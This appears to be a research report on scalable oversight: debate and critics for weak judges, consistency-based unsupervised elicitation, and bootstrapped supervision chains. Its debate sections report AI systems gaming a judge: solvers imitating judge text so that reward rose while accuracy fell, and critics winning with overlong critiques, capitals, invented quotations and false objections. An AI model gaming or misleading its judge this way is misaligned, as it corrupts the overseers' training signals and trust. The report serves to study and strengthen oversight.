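Lang and colleagues trained their weak models on thousands of correctly labelled debates before using them to label anything. A simpler arrangement skips this training. A strong model answers a question, a second copy of it criticises the answer, and a weaker judge reads both and decides whether the answer is right. The developer then uses the verdict as a training label or a reward. The critic is worth including only if it makes the judge more accurate.

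### Mixed results in 2024

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine tasks, each with 128 two-answer questions. The debaters were Google's Gemini Pro 1.5. The same model also served as a judge, as did three weaker models on the eight text tasks. On every task, debate beat consultancy with assigned sides, the weak baseline that Lang and colleagues also used.

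When the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see, all but the weakest judge did better with debate than alone. On text tasks with no hidden article, such as mathematics and logic, debate helped GPT-3.5 a little, made no statistically significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0, and made Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 do worse. Gemma was probably too weak to use the arguments, while Pro 1.5 was judging debates between copies of itself, which had no abilities it lacked.

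In other cases, the advocate argued for the answer it believed. A judge who heard only that advocate tended to agree with it whether it was right or wrong. With an opponent present, the judge did slightly worse when the advocate was right and much better when it was wrong.

### Five pairs of debaters and judges

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, dropped the forced advocacy. A proposer wrote an answer, and a critic from the same model decided whether to agree with it and gave reasons. Both then made two rounds of speeches, and a weaker judge ruled on the answer. In the baseline, the proposer defended its answer without a critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems from CodeContests+, where hidden tests determine whether an answer is right, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where a model must infer a rule from example grids and produce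 the exact output for a new one.

Their main measure is macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on right and wrong answers and averages the two scores. If A is the number of right answers the judge approves, R the number of wrong answers it rejects, and E the number of verdicts it gets wrong, then

$$\text{macro-F1} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2A}{2A+E} + \frac{2R}{2R+E}\right)$$

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 75 of the 120 puzzles. After one-sided advocacy, its judge approved 74 of the right answers and 22 of the 45 wrong ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.77. With a critic, it approved all 75 right answers and 10 wrong ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.91. A judge that approved everything would be 62.5% accurate but have a macro-F1 of only 0.38.

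The table gives macro-F1 for all five pairs. The critic's scores are calculated from the published shares of right and wrong decisions, counting its decision to agree or disagree as a verdict.

| Debater / judge | Task | Judge, answer only | Critic | Judge after advocacy | Judge after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
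| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Debate beat one-sided advocacy by 14 to 16 points on the first three pairs and made no significant difference on the other two. The gain on the first pair depends partly on the judge's prompt. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and construct its own test. A simpler prompt improved the judge's performance without a critic, and the gain fell from 14 points to 7.

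Most of the improvement came from fewer false approvals, meaning wrong answers that the judge accepted. They fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points on the three successful pairs, while false rejections changed by less than 3 points. These figures are shares of all answers. As a share of wrong answers, false approvals fell with a critic from about 61% to 33% for the Qwen pair, from 49% to 22% for Gemini and from 70% to 47% for Opus.

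False approvals are more dangerous in training than false rejections, because they reward mistakes that the policy can then learn to exploit, while a false rejection only withholds a deserved reward. False rejections can still do damage when they follow a pattern. For example, a judge that always rejects an unfamiliar but valid method will teach the policy to avoid it.

### What the critic has to add

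Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic classifies answers better than the judge does alone and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of repeating them. The table fits the first condition. On the successful pairs, the critic scored 12 to 20 points above the judge working from the answer alone, while on the other two it scored level with the judge or below it. The strong model was better at checking answers than at producing them in all five pairs, so that advantage isn't enough by itself.

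They also replaced the 35B judge in the first pair with the 122B model, the same size as the critic. The new judge scored 0.80 from the answer alone, compared with 0.66 for the old one, but the two scored nearly the same after debate. Debate's lead over advocacy shrank to 3.3 points, and to a statistically insignificant 1.9 with the simpler prompt, so the critic helped less when the judge was nearly as good as the critic.

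Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review transcripts against a questionnaire to test whether judges checked the critic's claims. In the successful pairs, judges did their own checking in at least 91% of correct verdicts after debate. For gpt-oss-20B, the share fell from 82% after advocacy to 31% after debate, and for Qwen3-4B from 67% to 53%. The researchers had not yet compared Opus's labels with human ones.

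One programming problem asks for a tree with a given sum of subtree sizes. The proposer's program accepted any sum of at least n for a tree with n nodes, but the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge reran the sample inputs and approved the program. When a critic pointed out the correct bound, the judge tried three nodes with a sum of 3, saw that the smallest possible sum was 5, and rejected the program. In another case, the critic correctly warned that a program gave the wrong answer for an input of zero, but the gpt-oss judge invented a special case that wasn't in the code, concluded that the program handled zero, and approved it with 99% confidence.

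Elasky and colleagues describe their condition as a hypothesis, since five pairs can't establish it. The same two pairs failed both parts of the condition, so the experiment can't show whether either part is enough by itself. The pairs also differ in general ability and task, and both logic pairs succeeded while two of the three code pairs failed.

Their later results make the requirement about checking less certain. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) reports that the 35B judge's recall, the share of cases it identifies correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop is due to difficulty, because a good critic mostly makes mistakes on hard problems. But the researchers suspect that the judge was largely accepting the critic's verdict without checking it. If so, the labels come from the strong model, and the judge adds little of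 the independent oversight it was meant to provide.

The same update added mathematics problems for three of the pairs, and debate beat advocacy in five of the eight combinations of models and tasks. But the natural baseline for a developer is a judge that sees only the answer. On mathematics, gpt-oss-20B scored 0.68 after advocacy and 0.75 after debate, but it also scored 0.75 with neither. Compared with that baseline, debate raised scores by 5 to 19 points in four of the eight combinations, changed them by at most 1 point in three, and lowered Qwen3-4B's mathematics score by 5 points.

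One reader objected that macro-F1 favours judges whose verdicts are more evenly split, and debate does make judges approve fewer answers. Elasky and colleagues calculated that this effect would explain about 1 point of the 14-point gain on the first pair. Plain accuracy also rose, by 7.6 points on that pair and by about 11 on each logic pair.

### Training against a judge with a critic

These experiments measure labels but don't train anything on them. The Gemini experiment that Kenton and colleagues published in 2026 uses such labels to train one model both to solve competition problems and to criticise solutions. The judge gives eight verdicts on each solution. The solver's reward is the share of approvals, and the critic's is the share of rejections, so the critic gains from a rejection even when the solution is right. The experiment uses the correct answers only to measure the results.

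The critic's effect after accuracy peaked matters more than its 2-point gain in peak accuracy. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and Kenton and colleagues found that the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth declined steadily. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained text imitating the judge or an opponent. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the correlation held up much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak, which would make it easier to choose a checkpoint without labels for hard problems.

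Some of the delay may come from slower training. The debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. Kenton and colleagues don't describe a baseline run with training slowed to match. The three baseline runs differed only in random seed, while the four debate runs used different limits on critique length or a different prompt.

The critic learned to exploit the judge too. Without a length limit, it won almost every debate by writing long critiques, and Kenton and colleagues report that the solver's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. Even with a limit, some critiques used capital letters and claims of catastrophic flaws. The researchers accept this because they would deploy only the solver's first answer, and the critic is there to make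 that answer hard to attack. They cite concurrent work by Wells and others in which accuracy also rose but the critic misled the judge with spurious objections.

A critic that classifies solutions well may also fail to persuade the judge. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when correct labels determined its reward, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on persuading the judge to reach the right verdict. Preliminary runs with a fixed critic did no better than training without a critic, and sometimes did worse. A critic that helps label a fixed set of answers may therefore not protect a judge from a policy that keeps changing.

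### Whether longer debates help

Elasky and colleagues found that the critic's first message provided almost all the benefit. On the successful pairs, judges reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether or not they saw the later speeches. For Qwen3-4B, the later speeches turned 104 rejections into approvals and 28 approvals into rejections, with no gain in macro-F1. Leaving them out also cut the estimated cost of judging the 976 programming problems with the first pair from $58 to $21. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three, and Lang and colleagues found that their debates became less useful beyond three turns.

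In the 2026 training runs, adding a third turn, in which the solver answers the critic, did not help with the standard judge. It helped when the researchers weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words. With the third turn, the weakened judge's verdicts stayed reliable for longer, and the solver came close to the accuracy it reached with the standard judge and one critique.

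Judge weakness alone can't explain this, because Qwen3-4B was also weak but gained nothing from rebuttals. Training may be the difference. In the May 2026 experiments, the critic had no incentive to attack a correct answer, so the proposer had few false objections to refute. During training with the weakened judge, the critic learned to invent quotations and errors, which gave the solver something to refute. The judges were also weak in different ways. The weakened judge was a capable model without room to work through the problem, whereas Qwen3-4B may lack the ability to follow the argument. Nobody has varied training and judge ability separately, so a developer should start with a single critique and add a reply only if tests show that the critic is misleading the judge.

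### A check before adding a critic

Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring the critic and judge on a small labelled sample of the target task, then reading transcripts to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims. For a pipeline that covers both easy and hard problems, the check needs to be more detailed:

1. Collect the policy's answers at each difficulty level, with expert labels for at least some hard problems. Aim for 50 or more wrong answers per level. That is enough to detect a fall in false approvals from 60% to 35%, but detecting a fall to 50% takes about 200.
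2. Check the labels themselves. In earlier debate experiments on BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, judges falsely approved 90% of wrong answers with debate and 30% without it. Elasky and colleagues traced the difference to ambiguous instructions and faulty tests.
3. At each level, record the judge's verdict from the answer alone, the critic's verdict, and the judge's verdict after reading the critique. Leave the critic out at levels where it doesn't beat the judge.
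4. Separate the cases where the critic was right from those where it was wrong. Then give the judge some false objections to correct answers and some endorsements of wrong ones. If it accepts most of them, it is copying the critic.
5. Repeat the check during training with new answers, because both the policy and the critic will have changed.

A good result on easy problems may not carry over to hard ones, even if the judge's error rates stay the same. Suppose the judge rewards 95% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones at every difficulty level. If the policy solves 80% of easy problems, about 6% of the rewarded answers are wrong. If it solves 20% of hard problems, about 51% are wrong.

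The critic's advantage may also shrink. The reviewer found that when critics endorsed wrong answers, they had accepted the proposer's framing of the problem in 85% to 100% of cases. A critic from the same model is more likely to repeat the proposer's mistake on problems the model finds hard. Judges may become less reliable too. In the 2024 study, they did worse when a lone advocate had chosen a wrong answer itself than when the researchers had assigned it one. The researchers suspect this is because models choose wrong answers mostly on harder questions.

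A judge can still use a critic's objections well on problems it usually can't solve, as Gemini 3 Flash did on logic puzzles, only 12.5% of which it could solve itself. Each puzzle comes with worked examples, so the judge could test a proposed rule against them without having to find the rule itself. But checking the decisive step in a hard proof may take an expert. Elasky and colleagues haven't examined whether difficulty predicts when a critique changes the verdict. If the critic's lead, or the judge's ability to reject false objections, declines from level 1 to level 3, a developer would need expert labels from levels 4 and 5 before assuming that the critic helps there.

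## Anchoring consistency methods with a few trusted easy labels

Unlike filters, debates and critics, which try to make a supervisor's verdicts more accurate, consistency methods start with no verdicts and search for a set of labels that fit together. This can work because a pretrained model already has concepts, such as that of a correct solution, and can easily predict labels that follow a familiar concept from one another. But labels that track what most people believe, or what a professor would say, can also fit together. A few trusted easy labels might show which concept the developer wants.

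### Internal Coherence Maximization

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, scores a set of labels D in two ways. One is mutual predictability. The algorithm hides one label, shows the pretrained model all the others, and records how probable the model finds the hidden label. It repeats this for every item and adds up the logarithms:

$$P(D) = \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, D \setminus \{(x_i, y_i)\})$$

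The other, I(D), is the number of contradictions between labels. The total score is U(D) = αP(D) − I(D), where α is usually 50 and sometimes 20 or 30.

The contradiction count matters because a set in which every label is "true" is perfectly predictable. For Alpaca, a data set of paired assistant answers, the consistency rule was that A cannot be better than B if B is better than A. When Wen and colleagues removed this rule, the search almost always ended with every label "true".

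One of their examples has four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests. Exactly one claim in each pair can be true, which leaves 4 of the 16 possible labellings. Two of those treat lying and hacking alike, so the labels within each predict each other well. One marks honesty and correct code as more harmless, and the other marks lying and hacking as more harmless. The model favors the first only because it has already learned what "harmless" means.

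Checking every possible labelling is infeasible, so the algorithm searches step by step:

1. Choose eight items and label them at random.
2. Pick another item, which may already have a label. Favour unlabelled items that share a consistency rule with labelled ones.
3. Give it the label the model finds most probable, given all the other labels.
4. Resolve any contradictions this creates by trying the consistent options for each pair and keeping the one with the highest score.
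5. Keep the change if U(D) rises. If it falls by Δ, keep the change with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is a temperature that declines as the search goes on.
6. Return to step 2.

Step 5 lets the search escape early mistakes. With the published settings, a change that lowers the score by 2 has an 82% chance of being kept at the first step and about a 21% chance at the thousandth. The search needed two to four steps per item on average.

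Mutual predictability approximates the joint likelihood of the whole label set and takes less compute to calculate. According to *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, the two roughly agree once the existing labels already carry most of the available information, but they treat the first few labels differently. Suppose one concept determines every label, and the model gives that concept a 1 in 1,000 chance before it sees any labels. The joint likelihood includes a penalty of about 10 bits for the concept's low initial probability, while mutual predictability includes no such penalty because any single label follows from the rest. An unlikely concept can therefore score as well as a likely one, and the result may depend on where the search begins.

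### Results, and a simpler explanation for them

For each of the first three tasks below, Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 models on about 2,000 to 2,500 labels from the search. The "supervised" column shows results from training on correct labels, or on crowdworkers' labels for Alpaca.

| Task | Before training | Supervised | ICM | Labels from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, judging solutions | 48% | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% |
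| TruthfulQA, spotting misconceptions | 60% | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% |
| Alpaca, comparing answers | 50% | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% |
| Guessing a blogger's gender | about 65% | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% |

On the gender task, people were right only 60% of the time, so the method recovered an ability that its human supervisors lacked.

The researchers also used the large-scale version to train a reward model for Claude 4 Sonnet, then trained an assistant against that reward model. A production reward model based on Claude 4 Opus scored this assistant about as highly on average as one trained with human labels. The assistant trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding.

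In a task designed to defeat the method, the developer prefers any poem that mentions the sun, but the prompt only asks which poem is better. The search did no better than guessing because the model's concept of a good poem doesn't involve the sun.

In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested which parts of the method matter. Showing the model examples with random labels recovered 53% to 93% of the gap between no examples and many correctly labelled ones. They then used the model's predictions from one round as examples in the next, correcting them in between with the consistency rules. Together, these two parts of the method recovered 83% to 100% of the gap. Most of the benefit may therefore come from making the task clear to the model, which is easy to do.

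Their other findings give more reason for caution:

- With about 30,000 training items instead of 2,000, training on correct labels gained around 10 points. The simple unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing, and some collapsed to 50–55% accuracy. They did not test ICM at this size.
- The consistency rule for TruthfulQA groups answers by their correct labels. If the model recognises one false answer in a group, the rule can label the others correctly too, so this result used some outside supervision.
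- The original prompts ended with a stray space, which made Llama expect a number next. Removing it slightly improved the untrained model's accuracy.
- When they ran the published code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 items.

Choosing when to stop training requires labels, as it did in the reinforcement learning runs on MATH, but a held-out set of trusted easy labels might be enough to detect the fall in performance.

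### Why other concepts can fit as well as truth

An earlier method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), shows the problem more clearly. It trains a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The probe sees each claim twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and gives each version a probability of being true, q⁺ and q⁻. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) gives the loss as

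$$(q^+ + q^- - 1)^2 + \min(q^+, q^-)^2$$

The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalizes low confidence. A perfect truth probe outputs 1 for the true statement in each pair and 0 for the false one, so its loss is zero. But a probe that outputs 1 for the statement a professor agrees with and 0 for the other also has a loss of zero. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proves that arbitrary features can satisfy this consistency structure. Its experiments suggest that unsupervised methods find whichever feature is most prominent in the activations.

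In one of those experiments, described in a talk on *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, the model had to classify the topic of a text. The prompt included Alice, an anti-capitalist who answers every question correctly except those about companies. About half of the CCS probes learned Alice's opinion instead of the right answer.

Unlike CCS, ICM requires labels to be predictable from one another, and it was more accurate on GSM8K (77% against 67%) and TruthfulQA (91% against 63%). But this requirement doesn't remove the ambiguity, because Alice's opinions are also predictable from one another, and so are widespread misconceptions.

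### Three ways to add trusted easy labels

A developer could replace the eight random starting labels with trusted ones. On TruthfulQA with an 8-billion-parameter model, Wen and colleagues found that correct starting labels gave about the same average accuracy as random ones, with slightly less variation. Eight wrong labels caused only a moderate drop. Starting labels therefore matter little when the right concept is already salient to the model. They might matter more for a task like the sun poems, where the correct labels follow a simple rule that nothing in the search favors, but the experiment doesn't test this. The search can also change its starting labels, so a developer should keep the trusted ones fixed.

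A second option is to train one probe on both kinds of data, adding a supervised loss on easy items to a consistency loss on hard ones:

$$L = \lambda\, L_{\text{CCS}}(\text{hard}) + (1-\lambda)\, L_{\text{supervised}}(\text{easy})$$

The weight λ determines how far the probe can depart from the easy labels to fit the structure of the hard data.

The third option is to find many candidate directions in the activations without labels, then use the easy labels to choose among them. In the simplest version, the labels determine only which end of a direction means "true". EleutherAI, a research group, does this for a direction found by principal component analysis (PCA), the one along which the Yes and No versions differ most. Without the labels, the probe could have true and false reversed.

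### Stress tests of the combinations

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested the second and third options. They argue that standard benchmarks are too easy for these methods because truth is the most salient feature, right and wrong answers are evenly balanced, and every item has an answer. They built data sets that violate each of these conditions.

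To test salient features, they gave the model two solutions to a GSM8K problem and asked which was right. In one version, a professor endorsed one solution at random. In others, one solution had extra punctuation or a different grammatical tense. Two more data sets, LIAR and Civil Comments, already had competing features. LIAR contains political statements with separate labels for accuracy and political leaning, and Civil Comments contains news-site comments that can be toxic, sexually explicit, or both.

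To test imbalance, they varied the share of correct GSM8K solutions in the training set from 0% to 100%. They also used Ctrl-Z, which contains sequences of ten computer commands that are either safe or end in running malware. The Ctrl-Z training sets were 50%, 99% or 100% safe. To test impossible tasks, they mixed GSM8K solutions with political value judgements that have no correct answer.

The methods fell into four groups:

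- **Prompting.** The model judged claims with no examples, with randomly labelled examples, or with its own earlier predictions as examples. The last of these, called bootstrapping, stood in for ICM because it gives similar accuracy at much lower cost.
- **Single probes.** These were random directions, CCS, PCA, and an easy-to-hard probe trained only on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger.
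- **Ensembles.** These combined 128 or 256 random probes or PCA components. Consensus weighting flips any probe that disagrees with the ensemble so far on more than half of the items. Easy-label weighting gives more weight to probes that do well on the number comparisons.
- **A joint probe.** This trained on the CCS loss for hard items and the supervised loss for number comparisons.

The researchers also trained probes and chose prompt examples using correct labels, to estimate what was achievable.

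The table summarises the results. AUROC is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5. For Ctrl-Z, it measures how well a method ranks safe sequences above malicious ones. Canavan and colleagues show most individual scores only in charts.

| Test | Result for most methods | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K with a professor's opinion | Accuracy fell by more than 10 points | A few smaller drops |
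| GSM8K with changed punctuation | Within 5 points of normal | – |
| GSM8K with changed tense | Within 2 points of normal | – |
| LIAR, asked about accuracy | Labels matched political leaning better than accuracy | PCA ensembles |
| Civil Comments, asked about sexual content | Labels matched toxicity about as well or better | Bootstrapped prompting |
| GSM8K, all training solutions wrong | CCS and PCA did as well as on balanced data, or better | – |
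| GSM8K, all training solutions right | CCS and PCA did significantly worse | – |
| Ctrl-Z, 99% or 100% safe | AUROC of 0.75 or less | Easy-to-hard probe with Llama 70B: 0.87 |
| GSM8K mixed with political values | Nearly as confident on values as on mathematics | None |

They conclude that no technique performed reliably well across the three challenges.

The two results for one-sided GSM8K data are hard to reconcile. CCS subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version and the average "No" activation from every "No" version. If every training claim is true, each "Yes" version is true and each "No" version is false, so the subtraction should remove the information about truth along with the difference between the words. The same reasoning applies when every claim is false, yet the probes worked well in that case. A developer therefore can't predict from the theory alone how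 much harm imbalance will do.

On the impossible tasks, the researchers measured what share of the variation in scores came from the mathematics problems. This share would be 50% for a method that treated mathematics problems and value judgements alike, and would approach 100% for one that gave every value judgement the same middling score. It was below 60% for every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method. If the two groups had the same average score, a share of 60% would mean that the standard deviation of scores on value judgements was 82% of that on mathematics. In a post on the same work, the researchers add that bootstrapping ended up marking all politically liberal answers as correct.

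### Where mixing helped and where it did not

On Ctrl-Z, easy labels worked best when a probe was trained on them alone. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama, this probe reached an AUROC of 0.87 when at least 99% of the training sequences were safe. The imbalance did not affect it because it never saw those sequences. The joint probe and the ensembles weighted by easy labels also used the number comparisons, but none exceeded 0.75, so adding the unlabelled data lowered AUROC by at least 0.12. The consistency loss probably pulled the probe towards something prominent in the command sequences, such as their length.

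With the smaller 8-billion-parameter Llama, the easy-to-hard probe lost its advantage, scoring 0.67 against 0.75 for CCS trained on balanced data. The data set is also flawed because 58% of its safe sequences contain at least one command from a weaker model, while none of its malicious sequences do. A classifier could therefore partly succeed by recognising which model wrote the commands.

On LIAR, the PCA ensembles were the only methods whose labels matched accuracy more closely than they matched political leaning. Some of these ensembles were weighted by consensus alone, so the easy labels may not explain this result. The joint probe followed political leaning, as did the easy-to-hard probe by itself. On Civil Comments, none of the mixtures clearly avoided the competing feature. Canavan and colleagues describe the improvements from ensembling as partial because they appeared for only some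 features.

The weighting formula may have hurt the ensembles' performance. A probe's weight is proportional to e^((AUROC − 0.5)/0.1), where AUROC is measured on the easy labels. If one of 128 probes scores 0.9 and the rest score 0.5, the good one receives only 30% of the total weight. A probe that scores 0.1 would score 0.9 if its direction were reversed, but the formula gives it almost no weight. Reversing such probes and keeping only the best few would be a better test of whether easy labels can be used to choose among directions.

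The easy labels also came from tasks very different from the target tasks. Comparing numbers has little in common with judging computer commands, and a developer would normally have easy examples of the target task itself. Canavan and colleagues did try adding other simple labelled data sets on GSM8K, with similar results. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) reports a more favourable result for labelled probes. The researchers trained models to give untruthful answers in some contexts, and a supervised probe recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those in its training set. Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning or any weak-to-strong method, so a fine-tuned version of the joint loss remains untested.

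### How many easy labels, and which ones

The number of labels needed depends on what they are used for. To find which end of a direction means "true", nine labels are enough for 98% confidence if the direction is 80% accurate, but about 65 are needed for 95% confidence if it is 60% accurate. Choosing among many directions takes more labels. The best of 128 useless, independent directions would reach an AUROC of about 0.71 by luck with 25 true and 25 false examples, and about 0.61 with 100 of each. Around 200 labels is therefore a sensible minimum for choosing a direction, plus a separate set for checking the final choice.

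A few hundred labels can identify a concept the model already has, but they probably can't teach it a new one. In the experiments by Shrivastava and colleagues, the gain from 30,000 correct labels probably came from new learning, so anchoring is unlikely to produce the same gain.

The choice of examples matters as much as the number. If a professor's opinion matches the truth on 90% of easy items, only 20 of 200 labels can distinguish the opinion from the truth. A developer who suspects that a feature like this competes with truth should collect equal numbers of true and false claims with and without the feature, which splits 200 labels into four groups of 50. This works only for features that people can notice.

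Truth and human opinion are especially hard to separate with trusted easy labels, because people get easy problems right and so the two almost never disagree. A probe that learned to predict what a competent person would say would pass every check on these labels. Some of the trusted labels should therefore come from questions that most people get wrong but experts can settle, such as those about common misconceptions.

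Balancing the unlabelled data is harder. Canavan and colleagues suggest estimating labels with a weak classifier and then resampling, but they warn that this could run into the other two challenges. Resampling may also help little when the event is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 command sequences are malicious, and the classifier flags 8 of them along with 10% of the safe ones. Only about 7% of the flagged sequences are malicious, so drawing half of the new training set from them would raise the malicious share from 1% to about 4%. Writing or collecting more malicious examples would work better, although artificial examples may have salient features of their own.

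### Signs that the search found the wrong concept

Some checks need no labels for hard problems. The most direct is to change the question. If two different questions produce nearly the same labels, the method is probably ignoring the question. On LIAR, for example, most methods' labels followed political leaning whether the prompt asked about politics or accuracy. A developer can also add an irrelevant detail, such as a professor's endorsement, and count how many labels change.

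Items without a right answer are also useful for testing the method. If it is as confident about political values as about arithmetic, the developer can't use its confidence to tell which hard problems the model can answer. The developer should also check whether the scores mainly separate items by source, as CCS's scores did when it learned to tell mathematics from politics.

If nearly all the labels are the same, the search has probably found the degenerate solution, unless the data really is that one-sided. If several runs from different random seeds give equally high scores but different labels, coherence alone doesn't determine which concept the labels represent, and the developer needs more trusted examples. On held-out easy items, accuracy well below 50% suggests that the direction is reversed. Accuracy that is high overall but low wherever a known feature disagrees with the truth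 suggests that the method learned that feature instead.

A feature that is harmless on easy items can dominate on hard ones. For example, the answer-length problem in Ctrl-Z would not have shown up in number comparisons. As with filtering, the developer therefore needs a small audit set of expert-labelled hard items. The most useful items are those where the unsupervised labels and the easy-trained probe disagree. If the experts mostly side with the easy-trained probe, the consistency loss is doing harm and the developer should leave it out.

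## Passing supervision up a chain of models and difficulty levels

Bootstrapping divides the gap between supervisor and student, or between easy and hard problems, into smaller steps, whereas most of the methods so far try to cross it in one. Each trained model labels data for the next, so people only have to supply reliable labels at the start of the chain.

Each step in a chain of supervision can move to a stronger model or to harder problems. In the first case, a small model labels problems for a somewhat larger one, which then labels problems for an even larger one. In the second, a model learns from labels on easy problems, labels slightly harder ones, and trains on its own labels before repeating the process with harder problems.

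A pipeline can increase model size and problem difficulty together. Suppose teachers mark MATH solutions reliably at levels 1 to 3. A small model learns from their marks and then marks solutions at level 4. A medium-sized model trains on both sets of marks and marks solutions at level 5. A large model then trains on all the marks. The small and medium models each mark solutions only one level above their training data, and each student is only one size larger than its supervisor. Most experiments increase only model size or only difficulty, which makes it easier to see where a chain gains or loses accuracy.

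### The arithmetic of a chain

In this invented example, a weak supervisor scores 60%. Four successively larger models have strong ceilings of 65%, 70%, 75% and 80%. Each student recovers a share r of the gap between the accuracy of its labels and its own ceiling, so the score of student k is

$$s_k = s_{k-1} + r\,(c_k - s_{k-1})$$

where c_k is its ceiling and s_{k−1} is the accuracy of the model that labelled its data. If every student recovers half of its gap, the chain ends at 75.3%. Training the largest model directly on the weakest supervisor's labels, with the same recovery, gives 70%.

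| Recovery at each link | Student 1 | Student 2 | Student 3 | Student 4 | Direct jump, same recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60.5% | 61.5% | 62.8% | 64.5% | 62.0% |
| 25% | 61.3% | 63.4% | 66.3% | 69.7% | 65.0% |
| 50% | 62.5% | 66.3% | 70.6% | 75.3% | 70.0% |
| 75% | 63.8% | 68.4% | 73.4% | 78.3% | 75.0% |
| 50% at the last link only | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |

In the last row, the three intermediate models copy their labels exactly, and the chain does no better than the direct jump. The chain's benefit therefore depends entirely on the assumption that intermediate models improve on their labels. If each of them finished 2 points below its labels, the last student would reach only 67%, which is worse than the direct jump.

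*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) found that plain weak-to-strong training often leaves the student worse than its supervisors when the data changes between training and use. Each step up in difficulty is such a change.

The formula also assumes that the first supervisor's influence shrinks with each step in the chain. When r is one half, the first supervisor's accuracy has a weight of only 1/16 in the final score, compared with 1/2 in the direct jump. That is reasonable if wrong labels are scattered and each student corrects half of them independently, but not if the same errors pass through every step.

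### Chains of larger models

Burns and colleagues tested bootstrapping in 2023, mainly on chess puzzles. Each chain had two models of intermediate size between the first supervisor and the final student. Chess was a promising case because PGR was above 40% for some small gaps between supervisor and student but fell as the student grew.

Bootstrapping through the chain improved PGR, especially for the largest students. As students became larger, accuracy kept rising with bootstrapping but levelled off with direct training. In preliminary experiments, bootstrapping helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

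Burns and colleagues explain the difference by the fact that PGR on those tasks stayed roughly constant or rose as the gap widened, so smaller steps had no advantage. But this can't be the full explanation, because in the table above a chain beats the direct jump even when recovery is the same at every gap. If each link recovered 10%, roughly what they measured in reward modelling, four links would recover about 23% of the total gap.

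One likely reason this didn't happen is that PGR was measured with supervisors trained on correct labels. In a chain, only the first supervisor has that advantage, and the later ones may already have absorbed its errors. The same paper supports this with its finding that larger students agreed less with their supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did, so the intermediate models in a chain are the most likely to copy mistakes.

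Later work has found more benefit from chains. Uzunoğlu and colleagues applied their activation-based label filter before every step, and they report that gains compounded from one student to the next and that the chain beat direct training as the students got larger.

Their filter was accurate enough on chess to make this plausible. About 95% of the labels it kept were correct, even though the supervisor had only 0.6 billion parameters. On the difficult Omni-MATH problems, 69% of the kept labels were correct, so a chain that moved up to problems like these would start with much noisier labels.

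The filter also requires trusted labels at every link. It works from one supervisor's activations, so each new supervisor needs a new filter, trained on questions with known answers. The same questions can serve the whole chain as long as no student trains on them. Otherwise, the next filter would learn from answers that its supervisor had memorised.

Their results on direct training show how to tell whether a chain is worth building. On multiple-choice knowledge questions, they measured the share of the improvement from correct labels that a student kept when it trained on unfiltered weak labels instead. With Qwen3 models, this share was between 71% and 87% for students from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The largest student scored 86.0%, compared with 87.0% after training on correct labels, so a chain could have added at most about one point. With OLMo2 models on the same questions, the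 share fell from 91% for a student of 1 billion parameters to 12% for one of 13 billion. This drop looks much more like the chess results, and it suggests that a developer should measure the share at several gaps between supervisor and student before adding intermediate models.

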